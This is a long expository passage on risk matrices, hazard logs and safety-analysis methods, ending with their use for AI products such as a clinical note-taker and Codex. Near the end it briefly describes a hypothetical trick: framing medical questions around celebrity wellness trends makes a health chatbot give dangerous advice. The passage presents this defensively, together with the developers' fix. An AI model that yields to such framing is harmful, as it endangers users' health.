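Weak consistency alone rules out many designs. A red cell cannot share an edge with a green one, because the equal-risk curve through the middle of that edge leaves part of the green cell above it and part of the red cell below it. A red cell also cannot be in the lowest row or column, because the risk there can be close to zero. On a 3×3 matrix with equal bands, a hazard with severity 0.9 and likelihood 0.01 has a risk of 0.009. A hazard in the green corner, with both values at 0.3, has ten times that risk, 0.09.

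Together, the three conditions leave only one possible scheme for a three-colour 4×4 matrix.

| Likelihood | Severity 1 (lowest) | Severity 2 | Severity 3 | Severity 4 (highest) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (highest) | Green | Yellow | Red | Red |
| 3 | Green | Yellow | Red | Red |
| 2 | Green | Yellow | Yellow | Yellow |
| 1 (lowest) | Green | Green | Green | Green |

Many safety engineers would reject the bottom row, which gives the worst possible accident the lowest rating if its likelihood is in the lowest band. On the US military matrix, a catastrophic but improbable accident is rated Medium. The difference is justified because Cox's severity scale stops at 1, while the military's "catastrophic" category has no upper limit.

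Glen Alleman, who worked on a crewed spaceflight programme, raised a broader objection in the comments on the post. He wrote that likelihood and severity are both uncertain, so nobody should multiply them as if they were single numbers. His programme defined each level in engineering terms and used the matrix without multiplying them. The post's author agreed about the uncertainty but replied that Cox's results still apply to the many organisations that define risk by a formula.

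### A reversal on the US military matrix

The two hazards below are invented. The ratings follow the 2012 tables and their example probability bounds.

| | Hazard A | Hazard B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.0011 | 0.0009 |
| Loss if it happens | $1.1 million | $9 million |
| Expected loss | $1,210 | $8,100 |
| Severity category | Critical | Critical |
| Probability level | Occasional | Remote |
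| Code and risk level | 2C, Serious | 2D, Medium |

Hazard B has nearly seven times the expected loss of hazard A but a lower rating. The loss from B would be eight times the loss from A, but both are in the "critical" band, so the difference does not affect the rating. The probabilities differ by only 2 in 10,000, which is probably less than anyone could estimate, but they are on opposite sides of a band boundary. Hazard A would usually need a more senior official's signature than hazard B. A programme that chose other bounds would get similar reversals at other values.

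A matrix's ranking can differ from expected loss and still be reasonable. An accident that costs $90,000 and has a probability of 0.9 is rated Medium, with an expected loss of $81,000. One that costs $10 million and has a probability of 0.001 is rated High, with an expected loss of $10,000. Farmer's line for nuclear accidents applies extra caution to large accidents, so it would also put the $10 million accident first. But the same caution would only strengthen the case for ranking hazard B above hazard A.

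Splitting a hazard into several entries can also hide a risk. Suppose ten independent causes could lead to the $9 million loss, each with a probability of 0.0009. Every entry in the log is Medium, but the combined probability is almost 0.009, which makes the overall risk of the accident Serious. Test centres such as the Arnold Engineering Development Complex have good reasons for listing causes separately, but someone must then combine their probabilities.

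*Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) includes among its tests of a sound risk measure that the score for two risks together should be no more than the sum of their separate scores. Expected loss passes this test because dollars can be added, but a risk matrix has no rule for adding Medium to Medium.

### When a coin toss does better

Cox showed that a matrix can be "worse than useless" when severity and likelihood are negatively correlated, so that more severe hazards tend to be less likely. Suppose a 2×2 matrix divides each scale at 0.5. Hazards above 0.5 on both scales are High, those below it on both are Low, and the rest are Medium. Suppose also that every hazard's likelihood and severity add up to 0.75.

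| Hazard | Likelihood | Severity | Risk | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent and mild | 0.65 | 0.10 | 0.065 | Medium |
| Moderate on both scales | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.140 | Low |
| Rare and severe | 0.10 | 0.65 | 0.065 | Medium |

On this line, every Medium hazard has a smaller risk than every Low one. A team that used the matrix to decide which of two hazards was worse would therefore be wrong about every pair with different ratings, whereas a coin toss would be right half the time.

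This is an extreme case, and a matrix does better if hazards are scattered evenly over the grid. But Eight to Late points out that negative correlation is common, since many situations combine frequent small losses with rare large ones. Safety work tends to strengthen the pattern, because engineers try hardest to make the worst accidents rare. Nobody can tell from the ratings alone how close a given register comes to the extreme case.

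Even without reversals, a matrix gives many hazards the same rating. According to Cox, a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than 10 per cent of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. He also warned against allocating money by rating. Suppose a company has $100,000 to spend. It could spend the whole sum on fixing one High hazard and reduce its expected losses by $20,000, or fix two Medium hazards for $50,000 each and reduce its expected losses by $30,000 in total. Fixing the Medium hazards is the better choice, but the matrix doesn't show this because it leaves out the cost and effect of safeguards.

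### Matrices in the oil and gas industry

For his master's thesis, *The risk of using risk matrices* (2013), Philip Thomas looked for these faults in published examples, reviewing 30 papers from the Society of Petroleum Engineers and several risk management standards. He published the work with Reidar Bratvold and Eric Bickel in 2014 under nearly the same title. Bratvold had already presented it at the society's annual conference, where he noted that international and industry standards recommend matrices and asked whether the matrices work, according to Oil IT Journal's *Fatal flaws in risk matrix*.

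Most of the papers contained risk matrices with inconsistent colours. According to a summary in JPT, the society's magazine, some red cells represented less risk than some yellow ones. The designers had no scientific method for choosing the ranges on each axis, and many practitioners used the ranges in their company's best-practice documents.

Thomas, Bratvold and Bickel also pointed out that the ranking of hazards can depend on whether high numbers mean high or low risk. Suppose hazard X is in the middle of the five-point scales for likelihood and severity, while hazard Y is in the most likely and least severe categories. If 5 is the worst score, X scores 3 × 3 = 9 and Y scores 5 × 1 = 5, so X ranks as the greater risk. If 1 is the worst score, X still scores 9 and Y scores 1 × 5 = 5, but lower scores now mean greater risk, so Y ranks as the greater risk.

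The three advised against using matrices for any important decision. Their review is good evidence that badly designed matrices were common in the industry's literature. It doesn't show how many wells or platforms were less safe as a result, since an engineer may publish a matrix as an illustration and base the decision on something else.

### How people read a matrix

Cox and Thomas studied the grid itself, while *How People Understand Risk Matrices* (Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues, 2021) tested how well people read it. Its two online experiments with members of the British public used matrices modelled on the UK's National Risk Register, where each step in likelihood is five times the one before. Participants saw invented flood risks and answered 18 questions that required them to compare risks, such as which of two flood defence measures had reduced a likelihood more.

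In the first experiment, 1,426 people each saw one of four formats at random.

| Format | Average score out of 18 |
|---|---|
| Short paragraph of text | 7.21 |
| Matrix with square cells | 7.20 |
| Standard matrix with rectangular cells | 7.60 |
| Matrix whose cells grow larger towards the top right | 7.75 |

Only the matrix whose cells increase in size did significantly better than plain text, and the difference was small. The standard matrix, which most organisations use, had no clear advantage over plain text.

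The second experiment, with 1,273 new participants, also tested the numbers on the axes. Some people saw the five levels labelled 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and others saw 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625. Both groups read that each level was five times the one before. The average score was 7.61 with the 1-to-5 labels and 10.39 with the 1-to-625 labels, by far the largest effect in either experiment. The advantage remained when Sutherland and colleagues left out the questions on how many times more likely one risk was than another, which people could answer almost directly from the 1-to-625 labels.

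Even with the better labels, people got more than two-fifths of the comparisons wrong. Most participants had never used a matrix, and each matrix showed only one or two risks, so the scores may not apply to a safety engineer with a full register. People who already knew matrices did comparatively well with the standard format, but there were too few of them to draw firm conclusions. Experience with logarithmic scales may not be enough for people to read them correctly. Sutherland and colleagues cite a survey of professional ecologists in which 56 per cent correctly interpreted graphs with logarithmic axes, compared with 93 per cent for ordinary axes.

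Colour can also distort decisions. In a leaflet on further studies, the Winton Centre, the Cambridge group where Sutherland worked, reported that people preferred changes that moved a risk from one colour to another. Highly numerate people were the most likely to show this bias. The studies were still under review at the time, but hazards A and B show how the mistake could happen. Cutting A's probability from 0.0011 to 0.0009 improves its rating from Serious to Medium and saves an expected $220, while halving B's probability saves an expected $4,050 but leaves its rating at Medium. A manager who has to report the number of Serious risks has a reason to choose the change to A.

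### The case for keeping the matrix

Defenders of the matrix can answer part of Cox's criticism by using logarithmic scales, on which each band covers the same multiple. Suppose every band of severity and likelihood covers a factor of ten, and the rating is the sum of the two level numbers. Expected loss can then vary a hundredfold within a cell. A hazard can still outrank one with a larger expected loss, but only when their ratings differ by one, and the larger loss is then always less than ten times the smaller.

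The "remote" band of the US matrix is too wide. It covers a thousandfold range of probabilities, and the expected loss from a critical accident in that band could be anything from $1 to almost $10,000. Splitting the band into three would remove much of the problem without any new mathematics.

Matrices are also more defensible as a first filter. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Risk Matrices* recommends using one early in a project for a "coarse sift", so that engineers can analyse the most significant hazards in more detail. The US matrix is good enough for this at its extremes. If the losses are purely financial, every risk rated High has an expected loss of at least $10,000, and every risk rated Low has one under $1,000. The middle is less reliable because Medium and Serious overlap widely. This matters for the US military because the rating also determines who may accept the risk,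 long after any first sift.

Defenders of the matrix usually argue that there is nothing better to replace it. Engineers often have no failure data for a new design, and the Department of Defense considers its verbal definitions "necessary and appropriate" in that case, though it generally prefers representative numerical data. Julian Talbot (2018), a risk consultant, adds that a matrix keeps a workshop focused and prompts a discussion that is sometimes more useful than the rating. He accepts that people who are inexperienced, biased or pursuing an agenda can produce misleading ratings.

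A team that lacks data has good reason to be vague about a likelihood, but it can still record what it knows. If it believes the likelihood is between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000, it can write that range beside the code. If the log had recorded the estimates for hazards A and B as well as their codes, a reviewer would have noticed the reversal at once. Cox himself recommended caution and careful explanation of the judgements behind each rating, rather than a ban. A guest article on the website of Wolters Kluwer, an information and software company, suggests spending less time on whether a likelihood is a 3 or a 4, and more on whether the critical safeguards are adequate and reliable.

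### Registers that protect the organisation

A better matrix would not help an organisation that keeps its register mainly for show. Michael Power, an accounting professor at the London School of Economics, argued in *The Risk Management of Everything* (2004) that organisations were increasingly managing risks to themselves. A hospital, for example, has to manage both the risk that a patient comes to harm and the risk that people will blame the hospital. Power called the risk to reputation "secondary". He thought professionals who feared blame would become more defensive and less willing to use their judgement.

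A register can serve both purposes. The MOD's warning that a hazard log may come up in legal proceedings encourages accurate entries, but it also gives the writer a reason to consider a future lawyer as well as the next engineer. The lawyer may ask whether a hazard was listed, so a cautious writer includes every hazard, however trivial. The engineer then has trouble finding the serious ones, which was one of Haddon-Cave's complaints about military safety cases after the Nimrod accident. Power's book, an essay, offers an explanation for such behaviour but does not measure how common it is.

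For *Deliberate ignorance in project risk management* (2010), Elmar Kutsch and Mark Hall interviewed managers of information technology projects about known risks that the managers had treated as irrelevant. They sorted the reasons using an existing classification of ignorance. Some risks seemed off the topic, some could not be settled because people could not agree whether they were real, and some were taboo because mentioning them might alarm a client or another stakeholder.

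A taboo risk is never entered in the matrix, so its absence is harder to notice than a wrong rating. Kutsch and Hall relied on a few interviews with managers who worried mostly about late or failed projects, not injuries. But the same pressures exist in safety work. ESB's stations had a financial reason to exaggerate risks in their register, and a contractor about to hand over a product has a reason to leave some out.

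Drew Rae and David Provan, in *Safety work versus the safety of work* (2019), distinguished activities done in the name of safety from the prevention of harm in operations. An organisation may do safety work to show a regulator or customer that it is safe, to meet its own administrative requirements, or to express that it cares about safety. Only some of this work physically changes the equipment or workplace. A customer's audit might prompt a chemical company to add a column to its register and fill in 400 cells. That is a lot of safety work, but it makes the plant no safer unless it changes operations, for example through more frequent relief valve tests.

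Rae and Provan argued that the amount of safety work is poor evidence of safety, but they did not argue that all safety paperwork is worthless. A company that cannot satisfy its regulator may have to stop operating, and an auditor's question may lead someone to inspect a valve. Their paper is mainly a theoretical model, so it cannot show what share of registers have no effect on operations.

Australia's rail regulator has described what a neglected register looks like. ONRSR's *Safety Message* (2025) lists faults that the Office of the National Rail Safety Regulator had observed among railway operators, who must keep a risk register by law:

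- Some cells were blank.
- Some entries had a consequence score with no explanation of how anyone had calculated it.
- A likelihood might fall from 4 to 2 because of a new safeguard, with no explanation of how the safeguard would reduce it.
- Operators had rejected safeguards without giving a reason.
- Operators often did not review or update their registers.

The regulator attributes some of this to spreadsheets. The law requires detailed assessments and reasons for accepting or rejecting each safeguard, and such reasoning rarely fits in a cell. The regulator advises operators to keep a short central register with links to the full assessments, and to make updating it part of the process for approving changes. It also wants them to use the register to make changes to the railway, rather than leave it "sitting on a shelf". The message gives no figures for how many operators had each fault,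 or whether those operators had more accidents.

### Leveson's objection and STPA

Nancy Leveson, a professor of aeronautics and astronautics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued in *Engineering a Safer World* (2012) that in complex systems, especially those with a lot of software, many accidents come from unsafe interactions between parts that all work as their designers intended. By this argument, even an honest, complete and current list of everything that might fail would not cover such accidents.

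One of her examples is the Mars Polar Lander, a NASA spacecraft lost in 1999. Investigators concluded that the most likely cause was a brief false signal from the leg sensors as the legs unfolded. Engineers knew the sensors could produce such signals, but the software treated this one as a landing and shut down the engines while the spacecraft was still above the surface. Neither the sensors nor the software had broken down, so a table of component failures could easily have missed the problem.

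Leveson's method, system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), starts from control instead of failure. Analysts first decide which losses they want to prevent and which hazards could lead to them. They then draw a diagram of who or what controls each process, including people, software and managers, with commands going down and feedback coming up. For every command, they ask when it would be unsafe. Finally, they work out why a controller might give an unsafe command, or why the process might not follow a safe one.

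The rocket launcher from the earlier example shows the difference. Its interlock disconnects the firing circuit whenever there is weight on the aircraft's wheels. STPA defines four standard ways a command can be unsafe.

| Type of unsafe command | "Disconnect the firing circuit" |
|---|---|
| Nobody gives it when it is needed | The circuit stays live while the crew load rockets |
| It comes when it does harm | The circuit disconnects in flight, when the pilot needs to fire in self-defence |
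| It comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | The circuit stays live for several seconds after landing, as the ground crew approach |
| It stops too soon or lasts too long | The circuit reconnects when technicians jack up the aircraft |

In the last row, technicians lift the aircraft to change a tyre, which takes the weight off the wheels and makes the circuit live while people are standing behind the rockets. The interlock has worked as designed, but the designer had assumed that an aircraft with no weight on its wheels must be flying. A calculation based on how often the interlock fails, such as the one in 5,000 that brought the risk down to Medium, would leave out this accident. The team could require a second condition, such as a minimum airspeed, before the circuit reconnects.

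STPA gives no probabilities, so it cannot fill in the likelihood column of a matrix. Leveson sees this as an advantage, because she doubts that anyone can estimate the probability of a design error or a software mistake. But STPA offers less help to an official who has money to fix only five of twenty hazards and must choose which.

Her objection applies more strongly to FMEA than to the hazard log. A log can hold an entry for a jacked-up aircraft as easily as one for a broken switch, if somebody thinks of it. HAZOP teams already look beyond failed parts, and the US military told its contractors to do the same in 1977. STPA does this more systematically in systems with many controllers. Comparisons of STPA with older methods usually count the dangerous scenarios each method finds, but finding more of them is useful only if people act on them.

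### Do registers reduce accidents?

None of the research from Power to Leveson compared the accident rates of organisations that keep a register with those of similar ones that don't. Cox studied the mathematics of matrices, Sutherland and colleagues studied how people read them, and the work on registers consists of essays, interviews, theory and a regulator's observations. Even the fall in deaths at ICI had several possible causes. The evidence shows how registers go wrong much more clearly than how much good they do.

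A direct test of whether registers prevent accidents would need a great many sites. Suppose a chemical plant without a register has a major accident once every 1,000 years on average, and a register halves that rate. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level, researchers would need about 47,000 years of operation per group, or 4,700 plants per group for ten years. They would also struggle to find a fair comparison group, because laws often require registers and a company that voluntarily keeps a good one probably also maintains its equipment better.

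Researchers could study frequent events more easily. They could randomly assign some sites to a new review procedure for their registers, then count overdue actions, failed tests of safety devices and small leaks. A fall in overdue actions alone would be weak evidence, since staff can close an entry without doing the work. Fewer failed relief valve tests would be more convincing, because a technician can test a valve without looking at the register.

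## Hazard logs for AI products, 2018 to 2026

The health service in England expects a hazard log for clinical software, including software that uses AI, although researchers have not yet shown how many accidents these logs prevent. A program that drafts a doctor's notes comes under the same safety standards as an electronic patient record. Outside health care, most published examples are proposals, small trials or analyses of a single product.

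### Two logs for one product

NHS England, which leads the health service in England, publishes two standards for the clinical safety of software. DCB0129 applies to manufacturers, and DCB0160 applies to the hospitals, surgeries and care providers that use their products. NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* explains that both standards date from 2009 and that the current versions, published in 2018, added medical devices to their scope.

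A manufacturer must manage clinical risks, keep safety documents and have a clinical safety officer throughout development. The officer, a registered clinician trained in risk management, approves the safety documents. Some products also need a Clinical Authority to Release. According to NHS England's *Clinical Safety*, the manufacturer must first submit a risk management plan, a safety case report and a hazard log for review.

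One product can therefore appear in two logs, one kept by the manufacturer and one by the surgery. The manufacturer knows how it tested the software, while the surgery knows who will use it and what those users will check. Both usually rate a hazard on a matrix of five severity categories, from minor to catastrophic, and five likelihood levels, from very low to very high, with each combination rated from 1 (acceptable) to 5 (unacceptable). Severity depends partly on how many patients are harmed, so one death is "major" and several are "catastrophic".

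The standards are under review, but the 2018 versions still apply. Digital Health's *NHS England launches digital clinical safety standards review* (2024) lists AI among the reasons for the review. NHS England then held 11 focus groups, all of which wanted to keep the requirements mandatory and thought the standards left gaps, including on AI. Participants also thought the checks on compliance were too weak. A public consultation ran from 29 June to 11 September 2026, and NHS England has promised a report on the responses.

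Health and care bodies are legally required only to "have regard to" the current versions of the standards, although NHS England calls them mandatory on its consultation page. Parliament has since created a stronger duty to comply with such standards and extended it to IT providers. NHS England expects to use these powers when it revises the two standards.

### A weekly dose recorded as daily

The following entries are invented. An AI note-taker listens to a consultation and drafts the clinical note for the doctor to approve. A patient says she takes 10 milligrams of methotrexate, an arthritis drug, once a week, but the draft lists it as once a day. A colleague who later prescribes daily methotrexate from the note could cause a fatal overdose.

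| What the entry holds | Manufacturer's log | Surgery's log |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | Draft note with a wrong, missing or invented dose | Wrong dose in the patient's record |
| Cause | The software mishears speech or fills a gap with a plausible dose | The doctor approves the draft without noticing the error |
| Accident | Overdose or missed treatment | Overdose or missed treatment |
| Safeguard | The screen highlights each dose and links it to the recording | The doctor compares each dose with the prescription record |
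| Evidence | Test on recorded consultations | Monthly audit of approved notes |
| Owner | Head of product design | Senior doctor |

In the manufacturer's test, the software gets a dose wrong in 1 of every 500 notes that mention a drug. If doctors miss one error in ten, a wrong dose enters the record once in every 5,000 of these notes. A surgery that produces 200 such notes a day would record a wrong dose about every 25 working days. Most of these errors would harm nobody, because a pharmacist or the patient would notice.

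The rating depends on whether the doctor's check counts from the start. NHS England's template has columns for "Initial Clinical Risk" and "Existing Controls", and Safehand, a firm that trains people in the standards, reports in its *Review of the DCB 0129 0160 standards part 6* that users interpret both terms in many different ways. For the same software in the same surgery, one writer might treat the check as an existing control and start from a likelihood of 1 in 5,000, while another might leave it out and start from 1 in 500, which is ten times higher.

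The doctor's check is also a procedure, and the US military ranks procedures last among safeguards. If the first hundred drafts are correct, the doctor may read the next one less carefully.

### From broken parts to misjudged scenes

The note-taker wrote "once a day" because its software misinterpreted the sentence, even though every component worked. Car makers faced a similar problem when they began to rely on cameras and machine learning, in which software learns from examples.

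Carmakers' main safety standard, ISO 26262, first appeared in 2011 and deals with malfunctions. It defines a hazard as a potential source of harm caused by a malfunction, according to *AI Hazard Management* (Schnitzer, Hapfelmeier and colleagues, 2023). Engineers rate each hazard by its severity, how often the vehicle is in a situation where the malfunction would be dangerous, and whether the driver could still avoid an accident.

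ISO 21448, published as a preliminary specification in 2019 and a full standard in 2022, covers vehicles that work as designed but interpret their surroundings incorrectly. Engineers first define the intended function, such as braking for pedestrians. They then look for driving situations in which the vehicle might not perform that function, and try to minimize the number of those situations.

Suppose a pedestrian carries a large sheet of cardboard across the road, and the software classes the pedestrian as a sign. The camera, computer and brakes all work, so there is no malfunction to record under ISO 26262. Under ISO 21448, the team would analyze the situation anyway, and might add a radar or train the software on more unusual pedestrians. The car still needs the older standard, ISO 26262, because a broken camera cable could also cause the car to hit the pedestrian.

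An average detection rate can hide such situations. Schnitzer and colleagues cite evidence that standard detection software recognised light-skinned pedestrians significantly better than dark-skinned ones. A team that recorded only the overall rate would not see which pedestrians were at greater risk. Situations nobody has thought of are even harder to track, because they have no entry until a test or an accident reveals them.

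### A checklist of 24 causes

Schnitzer and colleagues, who worked at Siemens and the Technical University of Munich, extended the idea behind ISO 21448 to AI in general. Their AI Hazard Management framework begins with a list of 24 "AI hazards". Eleven are technical, such as mislabelled training data, and ten are procedural, such as poor documentation. The other three involve social judgements as well as technology: discriminatory data, privacy and software whose reasoning people cannot explain.

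Most of these are causes rather than hazards in the usual sense. Incorrect labels harm nobody until the software makes a mistake and someone acts on it. For the note-taker, incorrect labels would belong in the cause column, and the log would still need to describe the wrong dose and the possible overdose. The list is still useful as a prompt because a doctor reviewing the log might never think of faulty labels.

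At each stage of development, the team picks the relevant items from the list and records why it left out the others. It then chooses a measure and an acceptable limit for each item, makes changes where the result is outside the limit, and measures again. If no change brings the result within the limit, the developer must be told and should add other safeguards.

Schnitzer and colleagues tried the framework on a neural network that detects current leaking from power lines to the ground, a fault that can start wildfires. They simulated the process by interviewing the lead data scientist and domain expert for four hours over three sessions. They ruled out discriminatory data as a hazard because the network used only voltage and current. Noisy measurements were a greater concern, so the plan was to test the network on disturbed data and retrain it if its accuracy fell too far.

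Retraining might improve the network on noisy data but make it worse overall, so the team would have to repeat the earlier tests. A change that closes one entry can therefore reopen another. Schnitzer and colleagues concluded that the case demonstrated the framework's effectiveness. The case was a simulation, which shows that a team could follow the steps but includes no measured reduction in risk.

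### OpenAI's analysis of Codex

OpenAI adapted the US military's hazard analysis method to Codex, a language model that wrote code from instructions in ordinary English. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) reported the main findings, and *A Hazard Analysis Framework for Code Synthesis Large Language Models* (Khlaaf, Mishkin and colleagues, 2022) explained the method.

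They first tested what Codex could do, since its abilities and failure modes were not yet well understood. Codex gave encouraging results with two or three related variables but struggled with four or more. Whether the code was correct often depended on a single word in the instruction.

The analysis covered six sources of hazard: the model's applications, its failure to follow users' intentions, system design, law, defence and security, and economic and environmental effects. Because these hazards included biased code and lost jobs as well as physical injury, Khlaaf and colleagues rewrote the severity categories, which are shortened here.

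| Severity | Harm |
|---|---|
| 1 Catastrophic | Death, permanent total disability, "direct harm", loss of the system or irreversible environmental damage |
| 2 Critical | Permanent partial disability; manipulation or discrimination that may put several people in hospital; serious errors affecting many people |
| 3 Major | Injury to a few people, or serious errors affecting them |
| 4 Minor | Injury or error without long-term harm |

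The categories overlap. "Direct harm" includes emotional injury, and one example is abusive text that makes someone suffer. Such text is catastrophic under a literal reading of the definitions, but it also fits the definition of minor if the distress soon passes, so two analysts could rate it three categories apart.

For likelihood, Khlaaf and colleagues used the five levels in the 2012 US standard, from "frequent" (A) to "improbable" (E). They published three sample entries from a longer list.

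| Hazard | Initial rating | Main safeguards | Rating with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex helps someone build a weapon or another safety-critical system | 1E | Limits on requests and on generating helper functions | 3E |
| Codex writes code that encodes bias | 2B | Usage policies, blocked outputs, documentation, better data | 2C |
| Codex adds further bugs to code that already has one | 2B | Code analysis tools, training, documentation | 2C |

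On OpenAI's scale, 2B was "unacceptable" and required stopping operations, while 2C required a decision from senior management. The safeguards therefore changed what the company had to do about biased and faulty code. They did not change what it had to do about the weapon entry, because 1E and 3E were both acceptable with management review. That entry's drop in severity from catastrophic to major is also hard to justify, because limiting requests could make a weapon harder to build but would not make a finished weapon less deadly.

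The final ratings, which took safeguards into account, were closer to what the US military calls a target risk than to a verified residual risk, because they were not test results. Khlaaf and colleagues acknowledged that they could not always obtain numerical data on likelihood, and that how far each safeguard would lower a rating was "still an open question".

The weapon entry had a likelihood of "improbable" because Codex could manage only narrow, tightly specified tasks. Khlaaf and colleagues warned that this risk might grow as the model advanced. A more capable successor would need a new rating even if every safeguard stayed the same.

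The team also identified a risk that the note-taker shares, that programmers might trust Codex too much and stop checking its work. They called this "falling asleep at the wheel" and suggested highlighting generated code and adding delays between requests to encourage review. The sample entries are a hazard analysis that someone could turn into a log. They name ways to verify the safeguards, such as continued testing, but have no columns for an owner, an open or closed status, or the person who accepted the risk.

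### Practitioners try FMEA and STPA

*From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2022) reports on interviews with 30 people who assessed the social and ethical risks of machine learning at six companies. The interviewer spent about five minutes explaining FMEA, using a car tyre as the example, and another five explaining STPA, which looks for unsafe commands, using a surgical technique. The participants then discussed how they might use each method.

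They liked the structure but doubted that they could fill in some of the columns. One researcher said that nobody could tell whether certain future harms were 10 or 90 per cent likely. Another had found it very difficult to get colleagues to write down a model of the entire system. FMEA requires a list of functions, but a large model's functions have no clear boundaries. When a model has many possible uses, its assessors also may not know who will use it or for what.

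The companies' incentives were another obstacle. Product teams earned credit for launches, which a safety review could delay. Some reviewers had no power to act on what they found, and people disagreed about who was responsible for testing a shared dataset. A log with a named owner for each safeguard would expose that disagreement, but someone with authority would still have to settle it. The interviewees had no training in safety engineering and were giving first impressions, so the interviews are better evidence of these obstacles than of how well the methods work.

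Rismani, Shelby and colleagues tried both methods on software that generates images from text (*Beyond the ML Model*, 2023). They held workshops with 15 artists and interviewed eight people who developed or evaluated such software. The lead author then did six analyses, each taking 10 to 12 hours.

| What they analysed | Failures found with FMEA | Unsafe commands found with STPA |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing the training data | 22 | 22 |
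| Combining the image model with safety filters | 14 | 16 |
| An artist using the finished product | 11 | 9 |
| Total | 47 | 47 |

The equal totals are a coincidence and do not show that the methods are equally good. The lists were incomplete and partly overlapped. Both methods showed that a filter meant to remove foreign words might also remove new English words, including those used by particular social groups. STPA also drew attention to people's actions, such as a responsible AI team sending its filtering requirements to the product team too late.

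Rismani and colleagues stressed that the results depend heavily on where the analyst draws the system's boundary. An analysis of the image model alone would have missed the late requirements. They could compare their findings with published problems, but could not tell how many of the new problems they identified would happen.

*From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) suggests drawing boundaries around the processes in which people or automated controllers make decisions. In a Dutch project, a program estimates a premature baby's risk of developing sepsis, and doctors make the final decision. If the hospital instead required doctors to follow the alerts, the program would effectively control part of the treatment, and a false alert would be more dangerous even though the software was the same. A hazard log for the program should therefore record what doctors are allowed to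 do when they disagree with it.

### A HAZOP for a vehicle steered by AI

Traditional HAZOP guide words, such as "more" and "reverse", suit fluid in a pipe better than a program that interprets camera images. In *A Risk Assessment Approach for Artificial Intelligence (AI) based Systems*, Colin Chambers (2025) tried new guide words for a small self-driving vehicle that carries materials around a factory. Chambers works for the Health and Safety Executive, which funded the trial, but the worksheets do not necessarily reflect its policy. He labelled them "conceptual". Three of the five worksheet rows are summarised here.

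| Guide word | Deviation | Existing safeguards | Recommended action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misinterpretation | The vehicle takes a reflective floor for open space | Remote override, emergency stop | Check sensor data in real time; test in more environments |
| Overconfidence | The vehicle misjudges its clearance and attempts a risky manoeuvre | Human supervision, restricted zones | Include uncertainty in route planning |
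| Drift | Movements become erratic as the surroundings change or equipment ages | Software updates, performance monitoring | Detect drift as it happens; adapt the controls |

The row on drift has a complication, because a software update is both a safeguard and a change that could introduce a new fault.

Chambers also used layer of protection analysis to estimate how often drift would lead to a collision. His worksheet starts with a frequency of one navigation error every ten years and lists four safeguards.

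0.1 per year × 0.1 (anomaly detector) × 0.1 (remote operator) × 0.01 (second sensor system) × 0.1 (emergency stop) = 0.000001 per year

This rate is once in a million years, ten times better than the target of once in 100,000. But Chambers noted that the anomaly detector might fail together with the main AI if both were trained on similar data. If the detector then gives no protection, the rate is once in 100,000 years, which only just meets the target.

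The remote override and the emergency stop have a similar weakness. The emergency stop's wiring is independent of the AI, but a person has to press the button. If the same operator is responsible for both and fails to notice the danger, neither will work. Counting the two as one safeguard, and leaving out the detector, gives a calculated rate of one collision in 10,000 years, ten times the target rate. Chambers himself concluded that nobody can assume such safeguards are independent.

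### Failure rates that vary with the input

*Blueprints of Trust* (Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues, 2025) proposed the Hazard-Aware System Card, a public document about an AI system that includes a hazard log, the safeguards against each hazard and a history of fixes. The proposal included recording the probability of a hazard "given an input value", because the makers of an AI product have less control over what people say to it than engineers usually have over the air supplied to a relief valve, which may fail more often if that air is dirty.

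The note-taker shows why the input matters. Suppose it makes errors more often when a patient speaks through an interpreter, and one surgery has many such patients.

| Type of consultation | Notes with a wrong dose | Share of manufacturer's test | Share at the surgery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without an interpreter | 1 in 1,000 | 90% | 40% |
| With an interpreter | 11 in 1,000 | 10% | 60% |
| Overall error rate | | 2 in 1,000 | 7 in 1,000 |

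The manufacturer's figure of 1 in 500 was accurate for its test but would be 3.5 times too low for this surgery. If doctors still missed one error in ten, the surgery would file a wrong dose about every seven working days instead of every 25. To work out the local risk, its log therefore needs both error rates and the surgery's own mix of consultations.

Some users also look for inputs that make a product fail. Sidhpurwala and colleagues describe a hypothetical health chatbot that gives dangerous medical advice when people frame their questions around celebrity wellness trends. This trick may work nearly every time, even if the chatbot rarely fails on ordinary questions. If it spreads online, the number of dangerous answers could rise sharply without any change to the software.

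### Updates that reopen closed entries

The chatbot's developers add the new hazard to the log as ASH-2025-0142. They adjust a second program, which checks medical questions, so that it is more sensitive to celebrity names, and they tell the chatbot to refer such questions to a medical professional. Version 1.3 of the card lists the hazard, the changes and a link to the incident report, so a hospital that still runs version 1.2 could see that it lacks the fix.

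In the entry for version 1.2, the developers report that they adjusted the model's parameters to make it faster and that "no safety components were affected". But the model writes the medical advice, so changing its parameters could alter how often the advice is wrong. The developers would need to repeat the safety tests before making that claim, just as the engineers in the earlier example had to retest the relief valve after the workshop replaced the compressor.

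Sidhpurwala and colleagues want software to produce much of the card automatically and to block a release if a hazard has no recorded safeguard. This check would catch a blank field but would not show that a recorded safeguard works. A stricter rule could reopen every entry that depends on the model whenever the model changes, and close each one only after the product passes the relevant tests.

AI developers can rerun a large set of tests much more easily than a workshop can retest a vessel. At the original rate, the note-taker would make about 20 dose errors in 10,000 recorded consultations, so a doubling to 40 should be noticeable. Rare errors are harder to rule out. Even if an updated model made no mistakes of a particular kind in 10,000 representative recordings, the manufacturer could be 95 per cent confident only that the true rate was below about 3 in 10,000.

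One reason NHS England gives for reviewing its standards is that developers now release many small updates, where they once delivered a finished system. Rismani, Dobbe and Moon add that people can put a product to new uses faster than its safeguards change. An AI system can also become less accurate without any update because its surroundings no longer resemble its training data, as in Chambers's example of drift. He warned that reassessing the risk at fixed intervals, or only after a particular event, can miss some of these changes.

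If a supplier replaces the note-taker's speech model without telling the surgery, the clinical safety officer there will have no reason to reopen the hazard log entry on wrong doses, and the doctors will go on approving drafts from a model the surgery has never assessed.

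## What standards and laws require AI developers to record, 2023 to 2026

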